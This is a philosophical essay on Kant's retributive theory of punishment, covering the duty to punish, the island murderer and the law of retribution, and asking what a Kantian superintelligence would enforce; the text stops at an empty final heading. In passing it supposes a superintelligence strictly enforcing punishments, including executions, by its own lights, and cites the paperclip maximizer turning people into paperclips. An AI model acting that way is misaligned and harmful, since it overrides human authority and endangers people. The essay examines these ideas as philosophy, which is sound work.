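# Kant's retributivism and a superintelligence as enforcer of punishment

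## Kant's account of right and punishment, and why a superintelligence raises the question

Immanuel Kant (1724–1804) was a Prussian philosopher who held that people can work out what they ought to do by reason alone. He applied that idea to criminal law and defended retributivism, the view that punishment is justified because the wrongdoer deserves it, not because of any good it does. In his severe version, courts must punish the guilty, the penalty must equal the crime (the *ius talionis*, or law of retribution), and a murderer must be executed even if the society that convicted him is about to dissolve. Kant's view bears on superintelligence, meaning an AI that greatly exceeds human ability in virtually every field, because some philosophers think any sufficiently rational being would come to accept something like his morality. If they are right, it matters how that morality requires wrongdoers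 to be treated.

Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Akademie edition, so 6:333 means volume 6, page 333 of that edition, whichever translation the reader uses. The Royal Prussian Academy of Sciences began the edition in 1894, and its volumes have appeared since 1900, according to the Berlin-Brandenburg Academy of Sciences' page *Kant's Collected Works*. Volume 4 contains the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), and volume 6 contains the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), the main source for his views on punishment. Volume 27 calls for more caution because it contains students' notes from Kant's lectures, and *Kant in the Classroom*, a guide to that material, describes several volumes of the edition as poorly conceived and edited.

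### The categorical imperative

Most commands of reason depend on what a person has already decided to do. Someone who has resolved to be in Berlin by noon ought to catch the early train, but this no longer applies if she gives up the trip. Kant called these commands hypothetical imperatives. A categorical imperative has no such condition and holds for anyone with a rational will. Kant thought that every moral duty comes from a single categorical imperative.

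Kant's first statement of the categorical imperative is a test for maxims. A maxim is the policy behind an act, of the form "I will do A in circumstances C in order to bring about E", and a person may act only on a maxim that she could also will as a law for everyone (4:421). Robert Johnson and Adam Cureton, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Moral Philosophy*, divide the test into four steps. The person first states her maxim, and second turns it into a law of nature by which everybody acts that way. Third, she asks whether a world with that law is conceivable. If it is, she asks, fourth, whether she could rationally will to act on her maxim there.

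Kant's example is a man who borrows money on a promise he does not mean to keep. If everyone lied whenever it benefited them, and everyone knew this, nobody would believe a promise, so the practice the borrower relies on could not exist. His maxim therefore fails at the third step, and he has a perfect duty not to act on it, which allows no exception for convenience. A world where everyone follows a maxim of never helping anybody is conceivable, but Kant denies that anyone could rationally will it. The resulting duty to help is imperfect, meaning that it requires people to help sometimes and to some extent.

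For punishment, the formula of humanity matters more. It forbids treating humanity, in oneself or in anyone else, merely as a means and never also as an end. "Humanity" here is the capacity to set and pursue ends by reason, so the formula would cover a rational being of any species. It allows us to use people as means if we also treat them as ends. A passenger who uses a taxi driver to cross town does the driver no wrong because, as Johnson and Cureton explain, the driver has freely taken up the work and could consent to the way the passenger uses it, for instance by agreeing on the fare.

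Kant holds that a court may never punish a criminal merely to promote some good, whether for him or for society (6:331). A judge who jails a man only to frighten others, for example, uses him merely as a means. The court must first find him punishable, and only then may anyone consider what use the penalty might have. Duindam's *How can punishment be justified?* reprints and discusses this passage, in which the criminal's innate personality protects him. This is his standing as a person, which he cannot forfeit by any crime. He can lose his civil personality, roughly his standing as a citizen, but others still may not treat him as a thing.

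### Right, virtue and the use of force

Kant's *Metaphysics of Morals* has two parts, the Doctrine of Right, published early in 1797, and the Doctrine of Virtue, published that August. In 1798 he added an appendix to the first part, answering a reviewer. His theory of punishment belongs to the Doctrine of Right, which has a narrower subject than morality as a whole.

Right (*Recht*) is the part of morality that others may enforce. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Kant's Social and Political Philosophy* sets out the three conditions Kant gives for it at 6:230. Right concerns only actions that affect other people. It concerns their choices, not their mere wishes. It also concerns the form of their dealings rather than what each party hopes to gain from them. A sale, for example, is rightful only if both sides agree to it freely, whatever the buyer wants the goods for. Virtue, by contrast,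 concerns inner freedom, which is a person's mastery of his own passions, and the motive from which he acts. A shopkeeper who gives correct change only because he fears the police does everything that right demands but falls short in virtue, which no court may enforce.

For Kant, an act is right if it is compatible with everyone else's freedom under a law that holds for all, where freedom means independence from constraint by another person's choice (6:237). Police and prisons constrain people's choices, but Kant argues that force against a wrong is consistent with freedom under such a law (6:231). A wrong hinders someone's freedom, and resisting a hindrance promotes whatever it was blocking. Force against a wrong is therefore the "hindering of a hindrance to freedom", and anyone who has a right is thereby authorized to compel others to respect it. For example, if a man padlocks his neighbour's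 gate, an officer who cuts the padlock constrains the man and frees the neighbour by the same act.

The argument works well for padlocks, but less clearly for punishment. A prison sentence comes after the deed, often when nothing can be undone, so it does not obviously hinder that hindrance to freedom. One could say that the threat of prison hinders future wrongs, but this sounds like deterrence, and at 6:331 Kant forbids punishing a man merely to benefit others. One of the main disagreements among Kant's interpreters is how he meant the two passages to fit together.

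Scholars also disagree about whether right depends on the categorical imperative. *Why the Doctrine of Right does not belong in the Metaphysics of Morals* argues that if the categorical imperative defines morality, right is not part of it. Guyer, in *The Moral Foundation of Right*, sets out to show that Kant's political philosophy does rest on his moral philosophy. The dispute affects what a superintelligence that accepted Kant's ethics would be committed to. If Guyer is right, an agent that accepts the categorical imperative is partway to accepting Kant's law of punishment. If he is wrong, the agent could respect every person as an end and have no view about punishment. Kant calls the law of punishment a categorical imperative (6:331), which somewhat favours Guyer. But he writes "a" rather than "the", and he may have meant only that the command is unconditional.

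### What counts as punishment

Kant defines the right to punish as a ruler's right to inflict pain on a subject for committing a crime. Duindam gives the usual modern definition, on which a legitimate authority punishes someone when it intentionally harms them because it believes they have broken the law. In his example, Alfred robs a Walmart and goes to prison for it. If Alfred's neighbour finds out and locks him in a basement, that is not punishment, because the neighbour has no authority. It is also not punishment if the government abducts Alfred because he knows its secrets, rather than because of the robbery.

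The definitions differ over wrongful convictions. If a court convicts Alfred, who is innocent, he still undergoes punishment on the modern definition, because it depends on the court's belief that he is guilty. Kant's wording requires that he actually committed the crime. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Punishment* (2001) would also change "harm" to "burden", since some theorists deny that punishment must be bad for the person who undergoes it. It adds that punishment expresses condemnation, which is why a parking ticket is a penalty and not, strictly speaking, a punishment.

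None of these definitions settles what could justify punishment. Everyone agrees that the neighbour may not lock Alfred in the basement, even if it is more comfortable than the prison. Locking someone up is ordinarily a serious wrong, so the state needs a reason that justifies imprisoning him.

### One robbery and three theories

Suppose that a court has convicted Alfred and that he deserves five years. Suppose also that he has since had a stroke, will never rob anyone again, and could go home quietly while the public goes on believing that he is in prison. (The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Retributive Justice* (2014) has a more lurid case of this kind, in which a rapist lives on a tropical island and reports to a prison from time to time so that someone can film him in prison clothes.)

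On a pure deterrence theory, the purpose of punishment is to discourage crime through fear. That fear is the same whether or not Alfred is in his cell, so holding him adds suffering and expense and achieves nothing, and he should go home. Negative retributivism holds that only the guilty may be punished, and no more than they deserve. On this view, Alfred lost his right not to spend up to five years in prison when he committed the robbery. The court may therefore hold him, but it needs a further reason to do so, usually deterrence or public protection. Here there is none, so he should again go home. Strict retributivism holds that the guilty must receive their punishment in full, whatever the consequences, so Alfred must serve five years.

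If instead robberies are spreading and a twenty-year sentence for Alfred would stop them, deterrence gives the court a reason to impose it. If the police cannot find Alfred, deterrence may even give officials a reason to convict an innocent man whom the public believes guilty. Defenders of deterrence reply that framing an innocent person would hardly ever have the best results, and that officials who allowed themselves such exceptions would misjudge when to make them. Critics answer that this still makes the wrong done to the innocent man depend on its effects. Retributivists of either kind have a simpler answer, which is that Alfred may be given at most five years and an innocent person may not be punished at all.

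Finally, suppose Alfred offers to name the gang behind forty other robberies if he can go free. A deterrence theorist will probably accept, and a negative retributivist may, but a strict retributivist cannot. Kant's example is a condemned man who volunteers for dangerous medical experiments on the condition that he is spared if he survives. Doctors would learn something that helps everyone, but Kant says a court would reject the proposal with contempt, because justice that can be bought is no longer justice.

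Most retributivists today are not strict in this sense. On their view, called positive retributivism, desert is in principle a sufficient reason to punish, but the drawbacks of punishing can outweigh it. *Legal Punishment* notes that on this view there are good reasons not even to try to punish all the guilty. Kant's text, read at face value, makes punishing the guilty a duty without exceptions.

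A purely negative reading of Kant keeps his limits on punishment but drops the duty to punish. *Retributive Justice* reports the philosopher Antony Duff's objection that if the only reason to jail Alfred is the effect on others, the court is using him merely as a means, even if it stops at five years. A Kantian can reply that at 6:331 Kant allows a court to consider usefulness once it has found a man punishable. But Kant is explaining there when a court may consider benefits, and he does not say that benefits could be the whole reason for the sentence. I think Duff's objection is a serious one for any purely negative reading.

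### Why anyone asks about a superintelligence

Most writing on superintelligence starts from a view opposed to Kant's, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose definition of superintelligence Sparrow (2023) quotes in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, formulated this view as the orthogonality thesis. His standard illustration is an enormously capable machine whose only goal is to make paperclips, and which turns all matter, including people, into paperclips. Intelligence in this sense is skill at reaching goals, whatever they are. Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* adds that such a machine might be excellent at moral philosophy, and could know what it ought to do but have no motive to do it.

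Kant thought that conformity to the categorical imperative is essential to rational agency, and Oxford University Press' *What might superintelligences value?* (2015) infers from this that the values of rational beings will converge. *The Challenge of Value Alignment* (2021) mentions that Derek Parfit and Peter Singer similarly hope that moral insight might grow out of the capacity for instrumental reasoning. A more general argument for convergence assumes that there are objective moral truths, that a superintelligence can know them, and that sincerely judging that one ought to do something brings with it a motive to do it. In a 2020 survey that Dung cites, about 65% of specialists in metaethics accepted or leaned towards the first of these premises and about 41% towards the last. Dung replies that the last premise only settles what counts as a sincere moral judgment. If a machine says that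 killing is wrong and then kills everyone, the premise implies that it never sincerely made that judgment, but this does not prevent the killing.

Dung's reply is weaker against Kant than against the general argument, because Kant was talking about rational agents, not skill at reaching goals. Johnson and Cureton describe a moral person in Kant's sense as one who necessarily regards itself as free and as bound by standards it imposes on itself. They think AI developers are nowhere close to creating one, and a machine that outdid every mathematician alive would not qualify just for that. So the orthogonality thesis could be true of intelligence while Kant was right about rational agents. Designers might also build Kantian principles into a machine directly, without relying on convergence.

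The content of the principles matters on any of these routes, but little has been written connecting Kant's penal doctrine with AI. *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023) considers AIs with a roughly Kantian code and concludes that they would have a duty not to lie to humans or kill them, though they might not care whether humans flourish. But Kant himself held that the state has a duty to execute murderers. A superintelligence that accepted the duty to punish as he states it, and had the power to carry it out, would enforce it strictly. It would have no reason to shorten Alfred's five-year sentence, even by a day, because of his stroke or his offer to name the gang.

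## The duty to punish and the last murderer on the island

The case for holding Alfred to the last day of his sentence comes from three pages of the Doctrine of Right (6:331–333), where Kant makes three easily confused claims. A court may punish only someone who has committed a crime. It may not reduce the penalty he deserves in exchange for some benefit. And a state must punish the guilty even when doing so benefits nobody. Many people who accept the ban on punishing the innocent would reject the duty to punish, and Kant says much less in defence of the duty than of the ban.

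### Guilt before usefulness

Kant distinguishes punishment by a court from natural punishment, in which vice punishes itself, as when a drunkard ruins his health. Legislators take no account of natural punishment. A court, he argues, must find a person guilty before it considers whether punishing him would be useful. Tunick (1996), in *Is Kant a Retributivist?*, points out that utilitarians, who judge practices by their effects on welfare, can also support a rule that courts punish only the guilty, because a practice without that rule would do more harm than good.

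Kant writes, "The law of punishment is a categorical imperative". He then warns judges and rulers, condemning anyone who searches through "eudaimonism", the doctrine that happiness is the measure of what to do, for some advantage that would release a criminal or reduce his punishment. Without this warning, the sentence could mean merely that criminal statutes bind everyone unconditionally, including would-be thieves, because its German subject, *das Strafgesetz* (quoted in Stuckenberg 2019), is the ordinary word for a criminal statute.

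Kant also attacks the saying, which he calls Pharisaical, that it is better for one man to die than for a whole people to perish. In John's Gospel the high priest Caiaphas uses it to argue for killing Jesus, so it is an odd saying to cite against leniency. Kant presumably means that trading justice for welfare is the same mistake whether it kills an innocent man or spares a guilty one.

A categorical duty can still apply only in certain circumstances. "Keep your promises" is categorical in Kant's sense, but it does not apply to someone who has promised nothing. Similarly, the duty to punish applies only where someone has committed a crime and a court has found him punishable. Kant excludes conditions that make the duty depend on a goal, such as "punish him if that will reduce crime". He does not say here whether the state must also search for uncaught criminals.

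### The bargain with the medical college

Kant's example of a forbidden advantage is the offer to spare a condemned man's life if he survives dangerous medical experiments. The offer seems to benefit everybody, including the convict, who agrees to exchange certain death for a chance of life. Kant's formula of humanity does not obviously rule it out, since the man wants what he is offered. One might doubt that anyone consents freely under a death sentence, but Kant does not raise this. Tunick thinks Kant's objection rests on desert as well as on the formula, because the man deserves a certain punishment and a court that gives him less does an injustice.

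Duindam explains the injustice through equality. Two people who commit equally serious crimes should receive the same penalty, just as a student who wrote an essay in an hour should not get the same grade as one who worked on hers for weeks. Suppose the man in the next cell committed the same crime but has a weak heart, so the doctors have no use for him. He hangs, while his neighbour may live in exchange for the use of his healthy body.

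This is a fairly good argument against selling sentences, but it does not establish a duty to punish. As Tunick notes, the case shows that a court which punishes must impose exactly what the criminal deserves, but leaves open whether the state must punish every criminal. A ruler who spared the man out of pity and got nothing in return would not have sold anything. Kant has separate doubts about pardons, but they do not follow from the doctors' offer. He needs the island example to argue that a state must punish even when it has nothing to gain.

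### The island

Suppose the inhabitants of an island all agree to dissolve their society and scatter throughout the world while one murderer is still in their prison. Kant says they must execute him before they leave (6:333). His first reason is that everyone should receive what his deeds deserve. His second is that "blood guilt" (*Blutschuld*) would otherwise cling to the people for not having insisted on the punishment, since others could regard them as collaborators in a public violation of justice. Kant requires death, even though the islanders could perhaps take the murderer along in chains, because of his separate view that no other punishment is equal to murder.

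Kant designed the example to exclude the usual reasons for punishing. The islanders will soon disperse and their laws will lapse, so the execution would not deter anyone from breaking them. The murderer is already in prison, so he poses no danger to the islanders before they leave. Protecting others might still be a reason to execute him, because the islanders must either free him or leave him to starve, and if freed he could kill again elsewhere. But Kant does not mention this danger, and it would justify executing only murderers who were likely to repeat the crime.

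Sharon Byrd, who reads Kant as giving deterrence a large role, thinks executing the last murderer would still have some deterrent effect. The islanders are moving to other societies, and on her reading, their failure to execute him would weaken respect for rights there. Tunick replies that Kant introduces the dispersal with "e.g.", so Kant's point cannot depend on where the people go, and that neither of Kant's reasons concerns future crime. Don Scheid, whose reading is close to Byrd's, suggests that sparing the man would amount to saying that murder is permissible near the end of a society. He concedes that the passage may be an anomaly in Kant's theory, which would be awkward because it is the best-known thing Kant wrote about punishment.

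The execution must also come before the dissolution, because once the society is gone there is no court, and whoever killed the man would be a private person killing another. Kant's example concerns a court with one sentence left to carry out, and he does not ask the islanders to search for murderers who escaped detection. The example is narrower than the principle he draws on, that *each* should receive what his deeds deserve. A reader who takes the principle as the real content of the duty will expect a much more active state than one who keeps to the example.

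### Why the islanders may not simply leave

The most literal explanation is that the world contains a sort of moral account, and the murderer's death balances it. Kant sometimes writes this way. Thomason's *The Symbol of Justice* discusses a passage in the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788) in which a man who enjoys annoying peaceful people finally gets a sound thrashing. Kant says that everyone would approve and think it good in itself, even if nothing further came of it, and that the man himself would have to admit that justice had been done.

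But nobody took that man to court. If what matters is that the wicked suffer, a bolt of lightning would do as well as a hangman, and there would be no need to hurry, since somebody could always catch up with the murderer in Lisbon. Kant's insistence on a court, and on finishing before the society dissolves, makes little sense on this view. It also fits badly with his account of right, which concerns outward acts. Moran and Timmermann (2025), in *Should Criminals Be Punished for Their Folly?*, note that the Kantian state leaves the punishment of moral depravity as such to God. (Kant muddies this himself by adding, just after the island, that death punishes murderers in proportion to their "inner wickedness".)

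Kant's own explanation of blood guilt suggests complicity instead. Thomason sees two difficulties with this reading. First, Kant thinks that people do wrong in the highest degree by choosing to live outside a lawful condition, so it is strange that he objects to the islanders sparing a murderer but not to their abolishing their state. Byrd's observation helps here, because people who leave one state to join another are not choosing lawlessness. Second, Thomason asks, following another scholar, why the guilt falls on the people when officials carry out sentences. One possible answer is that Kant gives the power to make law to the united will of the people (6:313), and the islanders have just acted as a people in agreeing to dissolve their state.

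I think the trouble with the appeal to complicity is that it assumes justice already requires the murderer's punishment. If justice does not require it, the islanders who leave him unpunished are not collaborating in a violation of justice. Complicity can explain why the ordinary islander shares in the wrong, but not why leaving the murderer unpunished is wrong in the first place.

Ordinary fairness might explain why the last murderer must be executed. Thomason reports Allen Wood's reading, on which a state must administer its established rules consistently and treat like cases alike. The man in the cell is the *last* murderer, which suggests that the island has executed the others, and he would escape only because his turn came late. Tunick shows how this could fit a theory in which punishment exists to keep the peace. People may set up a practice for one purpose and still have to apply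 its rules even when doing so does not serve that purpose. A football league exists to entertain spectators, but a referee must still award a penalty in an empty stadium.

I think this is the best account of the details. It explains why the man is in prison, why a court must deal with him and why it must act while the law is in force. But it is a rather weak reason to kill someone. Tunick imagines a state that executes Smith because it would be unfair to spare him after executing Jones for the same offence, and doubts that many people will find this sufficient. Jones gains nothing from Smith's execution, and an island that had never executed anyone would be treating its murderers just as equally. Tunick also thinks that blood guilt, whatever exactly Kant meant by it, implies a moral necessity beyond following an institution's rules.

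### Where blood guilt came from

Kant's first readers recognized the phrase and disliked it. Hüning (2013), in *Kant's Theory of Criminal Law and the jus talionis*, traces it to the theory that rulers punish crime on God's behalf. Benedikt Carpzov, who wrote perhaps the most influential German criminal law textbook of the seventeenth century, taught that crime insults God, and that God would send famine, plague, war, earthquakes and floods if the authorities failed to punish it severely. A Prussian code of 1721, three years before Kant's birth, contained a similar warning about blasphemy. Enlightenment jurists had spent decades attacking this idea. Karl Ferdinand Hommel asked whether it was consistent with God's attributes to ruin a million innocent people because a single judge had been lenient.

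When the *Doctrine of Right* appeared in 1797, Kant's talk of blood guilt looked like a relapse into theology, and one critic thought his theory of criminal law showed signs of senile decay. Herszenbaun (2019), in *Sobre el fundamento práctico de la pena en Immanuel Kant*, answers later versions of the charge of theology by pointing out that, for Kant, duties come from laws that reason gives itself, never from revelation.

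That is true of Kant's philosophy in general, but it does not explain why he used the phrase. The comparison with Carpzov is more useful. Carpzov's ruler has a practical reason to punish, because his country will otherwise starve. Kant kept the old word without the reason that used to go with it. On his island there will be no country left to starve, and he says nothing about God's anger.

Kant also opposed revenge. Duindam quotes a passage from the Doctrine of Virtue in which Kant says that human beings have a duty to be forgiving and that nobody may inflict a punishment out of hatred. This duty applies to individuals, so the court must still hang the murderer even though the victim's brother should forgive him.

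Thomason offers a different explanation, based on three other places where Kant mentions blood guilt. Two are in drafts of the *Metaphysics of Morals*. In one, Kant remarks that theologians found unpunished crime so unacceptable that they preferred to let an innocent person take on the guilt. The third is near the end of the published book, where he describes how people imagine justice as a power above even Jupiter, and cites a ruler who refused to pardon a murderous duellist for fear of bringing blood guilt on his land. Kant is reporting how people think, and he warns that this idea of justice goes beyond anything we can apply in experience.

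She concludes that blood guilt is a symbol in Kant's technical sense, a picture that helps us reflect on an idea we cannot directly perceive. His example is a hand-mill, which can stand for a despotic state because a single will drives it. Blood guilt stands for the conviction that wickedness must not go unanswered, and for how inescapable that conviction feels. The islanders see no point in executing the man because they assume that murderers were always executed for some benefit, and Kant wants to expose that assumption.

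This is the most convincing account of the phrase, but it gives the duty to punish little support. Thomason says explicitly that she is not arguing for a categorical imperative to punish. She describes a conviction that human beings seem unable to give up. That does not make the conviction true, and another kind of rational agent might not have it.

### A weaker duty

Suppose that we do share the conviction, and it seems to us that the islanders leave something undone if they sail away and let the murderer go free. Deterrence, reform and compensation for the victim cannot explain this reaction. It is some evidence that a crime by itself gives people a reason to punish, and not merely permission.

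We can test how strong the reason to punish is by adding a storm to the story, so that ten islanders will die if everyone stays for the hour the execution takes. I suspect most of us would think the islanders should sail at once, but would still feel that they had left something undone. If so, the example supports a position between negative and strict retributivism: the guilty ought to be punished, but other considerations can outweigh this. Kant would call that crawling through the windings of eudaimonism. But in his version of the story, nothing important weighs against the execution, except perhaps the murderer's life, so it cannot show that the duty to punish would outweigh other important considerations.

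### Can Kant derive the duty?

If intuitions about the island case cannot establish an unconditional duty, Kant needs an argument from his basic principle, but he never sets one out. The jurist Grolman complained in a 1797 review (quoted by Hüning) that Kant "forgot to deduce" his principle of retaliation, so that readers who did not already agree had only his authority to rely on. Vilhauer, in *Kant's Mature Theory of Punishment, and a First Critique Ideal Abolitionist Alternative*, likewise finds that Kant makes little effort to ground retribution in the rest of his moral theory.

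According to Vigilantius's notes on Kant's ethics lectures, Kant said that the link between moral badness and punishment "cannot be discerned through reason, nor proved either", and yet is contained in the concept of punishment (27:552). The wording may not be exact, but if the notes are right, Kant has very little basis for a duty to punish. A prize is by definition something that somebody won, but that doesn't mean we must hold competitions. Similarly, even if punishment is by definition something a wrongdoer deserves, it doesn't follow that anyone must punish.

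We can apply the universal law test to the islanders' maxim, which might be "When our society is dissolving, we will release any convicted murderer whose death would benefit nobody, in order to avoid pointless killing." We can easily conceive of a world where every dissolving society does this. Perhaps the islanders could not will such a world, if people in dying societies would then murder more freely. But that objection is about deterrence, and it disappears if nobody could have known, when the man committed his crime, that their society would dissolve. The outcome of such tests depends a good deal on how one words the maxim, but it is hard to find a natural wording that requires the execution whatever the consequences.

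Kant's principle of right looks more promising, because it already authorizes force as the "hindering of a hindrance to freedom". Vilhauer argues that it gives the authorities a duty to protect people's freedom by permissible means, but does not specify which means are permissible. He imagines engineers who build a corps of "ticklebots" that make would-be criminals collapse in giggles before they can finish the crime. These machines would hinder every hindrance to freedom without punishing anyone. The principle alone does not even determine whom to punish, since framing a scapegoat might also prevent crimes. In an appendix, Kant does say that the mere idea of a civil constitution carries with it the concept of punitive justice (6:362). But he immediately asks whether it matters what kinds of punishment a legislator adopts, and, as Vilhauer notes, Kant needs other principles to answer.

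Herszenbaun thinks the derivation can succeed. On his reading, the categorical imperative governs right as well as ethics, and reason attaches coercion to anything contrary to right because it hinders freedom. When I make a penal law, the part of me that legislates by pure reason subjects the part that is capable of crime to that law (6:335). On his view, reason therefore commands unconditionally that the state punish certain acts, and retribution and deterrence are consequences of this command rather than its basis.

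The weak point in Kant's argument is the move from permission to duty. At 6:231 he connects right with an *authorization* to coerce, and a person with an authorization may decide not to use it. If citizens have handed their power of self-protection to the state, that would explain why the state must use it to protect them. It would not explain the duty to punish on the island, which is supposed to hold even though nobody remains to protect.

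A more distinctively Kantian argument starts from respect for the criminal. On Campbell's (2024) reconstruction in *Followability, Necessity, and Excuse*, the murderer is a rational being who shares in making the law, and his own reason endorses the penalty. Excusing him would imply that the act was not really his, so treating him as an end in himself requires punishing him. If this argument worked, the duty to punish would follow directly from the formula of humanity. It explains well why treating a criminal as a natural hazard is insulting. But a court already acknowledges that the act was his when it convicts him, and it could express the same respect by demanding that he answer for the crime and make what amends he can. The argument needs a reason why only the deserved suffering would show him respect, and I see none that doesn't already assume retributivism.

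### What an agent would inherit from the basic principle

Scholars also dispute the prior question of whether right, for Kant, comes from morality at all. This is the main subject of *Law and Morality in Kant* (2026), a collection of fourteen essays edited by Martin Brecher and Philipp-Alexander Hirsch. In *Between Derivation and Independence*, a review of the book, Pinheiro (2026) reports that the contributors criticize one another's positions and reach no consensus.

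Moran and Timmermann's essay in the collection shows one way punishment might depend on ethics. If people could act only from self-interest, they argue, a thief who misjudged his chances of getting caught would be merely foolish, and we do not punish foolishness. For punishment to be appropriate, he must have been able to obey the law out of respect for it. This argument concerns who can deserve punishment and does not settle whether a state must punish everyone who deserves it.

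Marcus Willaschek, another contributor, distinguishes the question of whether Kant's theory of right presupposes the morality of the *Groundwork* from the question of whether that morality is enough to justify it. The answers have different consequences for an agent that accepts only the categorical imperative from Kant's philosophy.

- If morality is both necessary and sufficient for right, as Guyer and Bernd Ludwig hold, the agent is committed to right as a whole, including the use of force against wrongs. It still has to get from there to a duty to punish.
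- If morality is necessary but not sufficient, the agent has only part of what it needs. Willaschek now takes this view, having earlier denied that right depends on Kant's morality even to this extent. He thinks the missing part is the idea of rights that others may enforce. An agent without that idea could believe that theft is wrong and have no opinion about police.
- If morality is sufficient but not necessary, the agent arrives at right just as it does on Guyer's view. So might an agent that rejected Kant's ethics, which means that keeping the categorical imperative out of a machine would not guarantee keeping out his theory of right.
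- If morality is neither necessary nor sufficient, as Wood holds, the agent could treat every human being as an end and have no theory of courts or coercion.

None of these answers commits the agent to executing the last murderer on the island. Even on Guyer's view, the agent would need a further premise, that people who deserve to suffer must be made to suffer whether or not this protects anyone. Kant believed this premise but did not derive it from the categorical imperative. His basic principle might even count against it. *A Kantian critique of Kant's theory of punishment* (2000) argues that his penal theory is inconsistent with his own concept of law, and that deterring and rehabilitating the individual offender would fit that concept better. If that is right, a superintelligence that accepted Kant's principle and reasoned carefully from it might conclude that he was wrong about the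 murderer.

We should therefore not expect convergence on the categorical imperative alone to produce a strict enforcer. The enforcer would have to get the duty to punish from somewhere else, perhaps from designers who gave it Kant's conclusions along with his principle. Such an agent would execute the last murderer without needing a proof that it should.

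## How much punishment: the law of retribution

Kant holds that the kind and amount of punishment must equal the crime, a rule he calls the *ius talionis*, or law of retribution. Only a court may apply it. In *The Philosophy of Law*, W. Hastie's 1887 translation of the Doctrine of Right, Kant compares justice to a pair of scales whose pointer may lean no further to one side than to the other. He says that whatever undeserved evil a person does to a fellow citizen, he does to himself. In the modern translation that Vilhauer uses, "if you steal from him, you steal from yourself" (6:332), and the same goes for insults, blows and killings.

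### Why Kant wanted a fixed measure

Kant prefers equality because he thinks it alone can fix both the kind and the amount of a penalty. Every other measure wavers, he says, because it lets in considerations unrelated to justice. Hüning gives two examples of the problem, Christian Wolff, a leading German philosopher of the generation before Kant, and Wolff's follower Regner Engelhard, but does not claim that Kant was answering them in particular.

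Wolff and Engelhard accepted that a penalty should be proportionate to the crime, but they also held that the purpose of punishment is to prevent future crimes, and they chose prevention when the two ideas conflicted. Engelhard considered the objection that a thief should not hang because money cannot be compared with a life. He replied that legislators are fitting a remedy to a danger, not comparing two evils. The amount of fear that will stop a theft varies from one person to the next, so nobody can set an upper limit in advance, and both men concluded that the right to punish is "infinite". Wolff recommended dressing thieves in a special costume to show how vile they were. He also recommended putting the place of execution far from the court, so that a larger crowd could watch the condemned man pass and his fear could grow on the way. If the man died too soon, Wolff allowed the authorities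 to carry out the sentence on his corpse.

Equality protects the criminal better than deterrence does, because his deed is over and does not become more serious when robberies spread or officials grow nervous. Hüning finds Kant's reasoning here fully convincing. It shows that the state needs a limit that deterrence cannot supply, but not that the limit must be equality. A published schedule of two years for burglary and six for robbery would be just as fixed. Kant would object that the legislator had picked the numbers arbitrarily, which he thinks contrary to the idea of penal justice (6:363). That objection is fair if a court using Kant's rule can determine the sentence from the crime itself.

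### The insult, the blow and the theft

Kant's first example is a slander or verbal insult. A rich man could easily afford a fine and go on insulting people for his own amusement. Kant thinks the court should make him apologize and kiss the hand of the person he insulted, even if that person ranks below him, so that he loses roughly as much pride as the victim lost honour. Similarly, a man of the highest rank who beats an innocent commoner must apologize and then spend time in solitary and painful confinement, where he suffers both discomfort and shame.

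Kant matches these punishments to the offenses in effect rather than in kind, taking account of who the offender and victim are, so the first man is not insulted in return and the second is not beaten. He later describes this as following the spirit of the penal law if not its letter (6:363).

For theft, Kant considers what stealing does to property in general, rather than matching the thief's loss to the victim's. A thief makes everyone's property insecure, so by the law of retribution he robs himself of security in any property. He now has nothing and can acquire nothing, yet he still wants to live, so other people must support him. The state should not do this for free, so he must do penal labour for it, and he becomes a slave for a time, or for life.

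Waldron, in *Lex Talionis*, reads the passage as an exercise in universalization. The court shows the offender what his life would be like if everyone acted as he did. This resembles Kant's test for maxims, except that someone else runs the test and the offender has to live in the resulting world. Waldron notes that Kant's system doesn't generally require people to universalize one another's actions in this way, so Kant needs to explain why wrongdoing is a special case.

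Universalizing the thief's principle explains why he loses more than he stole, but it makes the amount of punishment harder to fix. Someone who steals an apple undermines property on the same principle as someone who robs a bank, so both forfeit everything. Only the length of the labour can differ, and Kant does not say what determines it. The labour itself depends on a claim about who will pay for the thief's food, so a thief whose relatives would feed him would presumably owe the state no work. Kant praised equality for settling the kind and amount of punishment, but a judge cannot use it to decide how long a thief's sentence should be.

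### Which likeness counts

Kant's early reviewers mocked the rule by taking it literally. One asked how a court could take a tooth for a tooth from a toothless woman. Another asked whether an adulterer should suffer adultery in return, and whether someone who killed through carelessness must die like a murderer. In his appendix of 1798, Kant specified that the *ius talionis* is "by its form" the principle of the right to punish, and Hüning thinks this was probably a response to such reviews. In formal retaliation, the gravity of the deed determines the gravity of the penalty, whatever the penalty consists of, whereas material retaliation takes an eye for an eye.

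Formal retaliation needs an element common to the crime and the penalty, so that a judge can compare them. Hariolf Oberer, whom Hüning quotes, proposes freedom of outward action as the common element. A crime takes away some of the victim's freedom, and the punishment takes away the same amount of the offender's. This fits Kant's account of right and would make prison the natural penalty for most crimes. But the court would still need a way to work out how much prison time equals an injury such as a broken jaw.

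Waldron instead holds that a punishment should share the features that made the act wrong. If a man shoots a shopkeeper on a Tuesday with an antique pistol, his punishment need not fall on a Tuesday or involve the pistol, because neither the day nor the weapon is what made the shooting wrong.

People usually raise rape to make the rule look absurd, so Waldron works through that case. If the wrong is "intercourse by a man with a woman without her consent", the court cannot do the same to a male offender. If it is "sexual violation of one person by another", the court can, but only by ordering officials to commit one, which Waldron thinks would corrupt them. He therefore looks for a more abstract description. He thinks that describing the wrong only as violence leaves something out, and that an adequate description may have to include trauma, indignity and degradation, which can themselves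 be understood more or less abstractly. He argues that the same method extends to offences with no particular victim, such as perjury and tax evasion.

It is hard to know how abstractly to describe a crime, because each more abstract description allows more penalties to count as equal to it. At the limit, every crime is an attack on someone's freedom and every prison sentence is a loss of freedom, so any sentence matches any crime. According to a review of Waldron's work, published on Jotwell, a site where legal scholars recommend articles they admire, the values behind the rule should determine the right description. The description, and the penalty it leads to, should reaffirm that the offender and everyone else are equals. That is a good reason to reject penalties that treat him as an animal, but it doesn't help much in choosing between three and five years in prison.

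### What no criminal can forfeit

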